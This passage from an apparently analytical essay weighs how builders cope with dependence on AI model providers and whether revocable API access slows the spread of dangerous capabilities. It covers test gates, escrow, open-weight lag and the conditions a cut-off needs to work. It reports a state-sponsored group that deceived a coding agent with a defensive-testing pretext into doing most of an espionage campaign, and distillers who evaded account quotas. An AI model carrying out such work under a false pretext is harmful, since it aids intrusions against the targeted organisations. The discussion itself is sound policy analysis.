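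The drawback is that the builder has to do the retuning before knowing whether it will be needed, and repeat it whenever either model changes. At the pace Verint describes, a builder with two suppliers would migrate about twice a year. The builder could use one scaffold for both models, but *Harness-Zero* (2026) notes that a shared scaffold gives up some of the gains of specialised ones, while keeping several means repeatedly paying for extra model calls and for software to choose between the scaffolds.

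Buying the same model from a second host requires little retuning. This would have helped during Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, which affected Amazon's customers much less. It would not help if a government order took the model away from everyone.

### Tests that can block an update

A builder can use its test set as a deployment gate, which a new model must pass before it reaches customers. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that must pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON (a strict data format) every time, and have no security failures.

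Thresholds like these are hard to set because models don't always give the same answer. Suppose a model follows the required format 99.5% of the time and the builder runs 200 format tests. The chance that it passes all of them is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A gate that requires a perfect score would reject this model almost two times in three, even if nothing had changed.

Repeating the tests helps but costs more. Wang and colleagues found that half of the apparent changes in their validation results disappeared when they reran the same tasks. Kapoor and colleagues' runs averaged about $1.84 each ($40,000 for 21,730 runs). At that price, running 200 agent tasks three times would cost about $1,100, and much more with an expensive model.

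Automatic grading introduces another error. Verint's best automatic grader accepted 90.5% of the correct answers to its own questions, but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. So if the true share of correct answers falls by 10 points, the grader's score falls by only 5.3 points (10 × (0.905 − 0.375)). Casey and colleagues corrected for this, but three people first had to grade a sample of 146 answers together.

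Builders also need tests during retuning. In 18 automated tuning runs by Wang and colleagues, changes to a scaffold fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134 others. A builder who tested only the tasks that had been failing would have missed nearly all of the new failures.

A builder can use tests to hold back a new model snapshot, but the same tests can at most detect changes to the provider's classifiers or servers after they happen.

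### Notice and escrow clauses

A notice clause gives the builder time to retune while the old model still works. If retuning takes six weeks, Cursor's 76 days would have been enough to avoid the drop to 45. With Windsurf's few days, customers would have used a weaker product for more than five weeks. The lasting loss of 10 points is the same in both cases.

To get longer notice, a customer mainly needs bargaining power, which small customers don't have. A provider might grant longer notice in exchange for a higher price or a minimum level of spending.

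Escrow is common for ordinary business software. A third party keeps a copy of the source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For a closed model, the third party would have to hold the weights and the software that runs them. Developers have strong reasons to refuse, since the weights are among their most valuable property. The usual release conditions also wouldn't cover a supplier that is still in business but no longer wants to serve the customer.

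For a fine-tuned model, the third party might need the base model's weights too. A large customer has a better chance of getting a promise of dedicated capacity on a named snapshot for a fixed period, but it would have to pay for the machines even when they are idle.

### Rented and downloaded open weights

A builder who rents an open-weight model from a host still depends on the host to load the right file and run it the same way each time. Kapoor and colleagues report that when DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model in 2025, Together AI began serving it under the old name the same day. They also found that OpenRouter's default settings could send one request to a heavily compressed copy of a model and the next to a less compressed one. The published weights had not changed in either case, but customers did not choose which weights to run.

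A builder with a downloaded copy of a model chooses the file, the compression and the software, and can compute a hash to check that the file hasn't changed. The builder may have to follow the terms of the model's licence. Changing the chips or the software can alter some answers, but the builder decides when to make those changes.

Running the model is the expensive part. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting that chip for a 30-day month costs $2,160. That would pay for the input text of more than four million of the contract firm's requests to GPT-6 Luna. Larger models need several chips, and the firm would also need people to keep the system running and secure. Verint ruled out some models because dedicated hosting outside the United States was too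 expensive.

A cheaper arrangement is to download and store the weights but keep using a hosted model. Storing 64 gigabytes costs very little. If the host changes the model or closes the account, the firm can rent a chip elsewhere and load its own copy. It needs to rehearse the switch occasionally with its test set, because a stored model that nobody has connected to the product may not work when it is needed.

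## Whether revocable access limits the spread of capability

A provider that can cut off the contract-review firm can also cut off a criminal gang or a hostile army. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep their most capable models behind APIs, even though this leaves builders dependent on those developers. The restriction is worthwhile only if dangerous users lose the capability when they lose access.

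### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the argument in detail, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. A model is both information, since its weights can be copied, and a tool that people can use. A developer who publishes the weights gives away both. An API lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information doesn't give the developer the same control as an API does. Microsoft researchers released the model for DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the code that produces its text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot.

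Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what, through safety training, vetting, rules and caps on requests. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. An API prevents unauthorised retraining but only hinders copying. Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence against copying, but the distillers of 2026 could get around them by spreading requests over thousands of accounts.

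The main advantage of an API is that the developer can watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. This matters because nobody can forecast all of a model's effects before release. A developer that has published weights can't take them back, and the recipients can pass them on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that recipients can also remove the safeguards, compress the model to run cheaply and build it into an agent without the developer's knowledge.

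### Enhancements that stop with the base model

Reversibility is especially useful if a model can become more dangerous after its release. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. They compared the techniques by how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a technique as a plain model trained with C′, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

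Researchers had a small version of GPT-3 propose 100 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and trained a second model to pick the best. The small version then beat a version trained with an estimated 26 times as much computing power. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much computing power as the original training, although answering each question took about 200 times as much as before.

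Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took the numbers from other people's papers and don't have much confidence in any single one. The techniques' inventors may also have chosen tests that favoured them. The review is still convincing on its general point, that many organisations can improve a frontier model even though few can train one.

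A developer's tests before release give only a lower limit on what the model may later do. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers apply protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They also suggest that developers monitor API inputs and outputs to stop risky enhancements. If someone builds a scaffold that makes a closed model good at designing chemical weapons, the provider can withdraw the model, and the scaffold stops working too. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it.

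An attacker who loses access to a model still keeps the scaffold and can try it on another model. A good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. On one programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, at an estimated 80 times the usual computing cost per problem. Someone who had lost access to GPT-4 could therefore have matched its simple-prompt performance on that benchmark, but probably not its performance with the same scaffold.

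### Five conditions for a cut-off to work

A cut-off removes a capability from someone only if all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notices the use | Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released its model | Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov |
| The provider identifies the user | Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers | Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans in June 2026 |
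| The provider keeps the user out | No customer could reach Fable 5 while it was off for everyone | Resellers replaced the distillers' banned accounts |
| The user has no comparable substitute | Many Windsurf users waited about six weeks for Claude | Chinese developers had offers from domestic companies before OpenAI's block began |
| The user has extracted nothing lasting | Windsurf needed Claude for every new request | Chinese military researchers kept the code Claude had written |

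If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). But they are not independent, because a well-funded laboratory can hide its identity, buy new accounts and train its own model, whereas a teenager with one account and no graphics card may be able to do none of these. Cut-offs should therefore work best against people with little money or skill.

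A provider can meet the first three conditions at once by switching a model off for everybody, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses using the model through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time, so having a second host did not preserve access. But a full shutdown also cuts off every legitimate user, and it doesn't stop people from using substitutes or what they have already extracted.

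### How long a cut-off can matter

The fourth condition usually fails eventually, because open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by comparing the date each major open-weight model's weights became public with the date the first closed model to score as high went on sale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had gone on sale 64 days earlier.

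Someone who lost access to Fable 5.1 on its release day, 1 September, would have waited 64 days for an open model with the same score. Someone who lost access on 1 October would have waited 34 days, and anyone who lost it after 4 November could have switched at once, given enough computing power. Raschka also gives a gap of 93 days as of 3 December, which is larger because it counts from Fable 5.1's release to that date, and no better open model had appeared since Kimi's.

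If access is cut off to limit one dangerous ability, a general score may not be the right measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* consider only cybersecurity.

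| Source | Measure | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General score, best open model at release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose a closed model that launches on 1 January can break into a certain kind of company network, and an open model can do the same six and a half months later, in mid-July. If the provider bans a gang of hackers on 1 March, the ban can keep this capability from them for at most four and a half months. That falls to three weeks if the gang regains access to the closed model through a reseller after that time.

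The hardest abilities may take longer to spread than these averages suggest. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them.

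For other attacks, the delay is already over. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the report). Banning someone from Claude or GPT would not prevent that attack.

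Estimates differ on whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity is now smaller than the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months (0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5)), but two fitted trends are weak grounds for such a forecast.

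### Slowing spread and preventing it

Even if every developer kept its weights secret, other developers would eventually train models as good as today's. Training a model to a given level takes less computing power each year, so more organisations can afford it, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years, even if chips did not improve.

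A ban can delay a person's access to a particular ability, but not for long if other developers reach the same level and publish their weights. It can still keep that person behind the frontier for as long as it lasts. A person who lost access to Claude in September could use Kimi K3.1 Pro by November, but Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi, and no open model had matched Fable by 3 December.

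How much it helps to delay the spread of a capability depends on the danger. A model good enough to guide someone through making a biological weapon remains dangerous even when better models exist, so delay only postpones the risk. Delay helps more in cybersecurity, because defenders with newer models may find and fix flaws before attackers with older models find them.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which helps only if they use it. Suppose organisations take six months on average to strengthen their systems, and the same share of those remaining finishes each month. About 49% would be ready after four months and 69% after seven. These are the two ends of AISI's range, so about a fifth of organisations would be ready in time with the longest gap but not with the shortest.

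Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that keeping a model from the public can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A state agency can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital's security team probably can't. In the paper's basic scenario, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. The chance of finding one within a year is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.

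These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. Unskilled attackers may have no other route to the capability, so withholding a model can deprive them of nearly all of it. Publishing also can't be undone. Depending on the assumptions, any of the paper's four release policies, from strict control to nearly unrestricted weights, can come out best.

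Selling access through an API avoids part of this problem, since defenders can buy it too. But classifiers sometimes block defenders' work, and in June 2026 defenders lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

### Harm before the ban

A provider usually cuts someone off after seeing what they are doing, which may be too late. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had told the model it was doing defensive security tests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They also report that a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and a ban could not recover the data stolen in them.

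But nobody would have been watching if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. A late ban still protects later targets, and the provider can use what it learns to catch the next group sooner. Both benefits depend on the provider monitoring its customers. When the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic explained that it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It admitted that this requirement hurt its relations with them. A law firm's clients, for example, may not want their contracts on Anthropic's servers for a month.

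### Who decides

Structured access gives private companies the power to choose who can use an important technology. Shevlane accepts that this is an obvious criticism and gives three replies.

The first argument is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law stops shops from selling alcohol to children. The second is that publishing weights doesn't give the public control either, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say over how others use it. Finally, Shevlane doubts that wide availability helps the weak most. An employer can use AI to monitor its workers, for example, but a worker can't ask to use the same system on the boss.

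The first reply is still mostly a proposal, because OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules and decide appeals against their own bans. The second reply is sound but incomplete. The contract-review firm mainly wants to avoid losing its product, and a downloaded model would let it do so without giving it any say over other users.

Government involvement doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US government suspended Fable 5 without publishing its criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a financial interest in saying this because it was losing sales, but its demand for a transparent process would also apply to its own bans.

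### Commercial and safety cut-offs

Providers also use their control over access to protect their business, as Anthropic did when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Customers therefore have some reason to doubt providers that cite safety when they restrict access. Dean Ball expressed such doubt over Fable 5's hidden limits.

A provider could reduce the suspicion by publishing separate rules for safety and commercial cut-offs and letting an outside body check how it applies them. Separating the rules would be harder for distillation, where safety and commercial motives overlap.

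Commercial interests can also lead a company to cut off too few customers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, studied how developers could restrict or shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The obstacles they list include harm to the company and coordination problems. A provider that bans a large customer loses the revenue, and if a rival then serves that customer, the public may be no safer.

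### Fear of dependence and the move to open weights

People who expect to be cut off may choose models that nobody can take away, which would weaken the provider's control over how people use AI. After the suspension of Fable 5, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

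Some evidence suggests that fear of losing API access has influenced investment. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes European support for the French open-weight developer Mistral to worries about foreign closed models, including that a vendor could withdraw API access. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025, nine months before the Fable 5 order, so the fear predates the order.

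It is less clear that ordinary customers have switched to open models because they feared losing access to closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two months to late August 2026 as a breakout period for open models. That period began around the time Fable 5 returned, but the paper emphasises that models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could now do many of the same coding tasks as closed ones. Open models are also cheaper. One long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers had good reasons to switch even if they had never worried about losing access. The Chinese developers who left OpenAI in 2024 don't settle the question either, because OpenAI had already announced that it would block them.

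Governments could respond by restricting open models too. The United States debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such restrictions on their own would push demand towards less transparent suppliers and make poorer countries more dependent on a few companies. Restrictions would also leave existing copies in circulation, including those that criminals already have.

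Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and keep the machines to run them, because the United States might restrict Chinese models and China might stop releasing its best ones. They estimate that a national system for sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier.

If China stopped publishing open models, American cut-offs would also become more effective. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December. If users had only American open models to fall back on, a cut-off could matter for nearly three times as long as the 64 days Kimi K3.1 Pro took to catch up with Fable 5.1.
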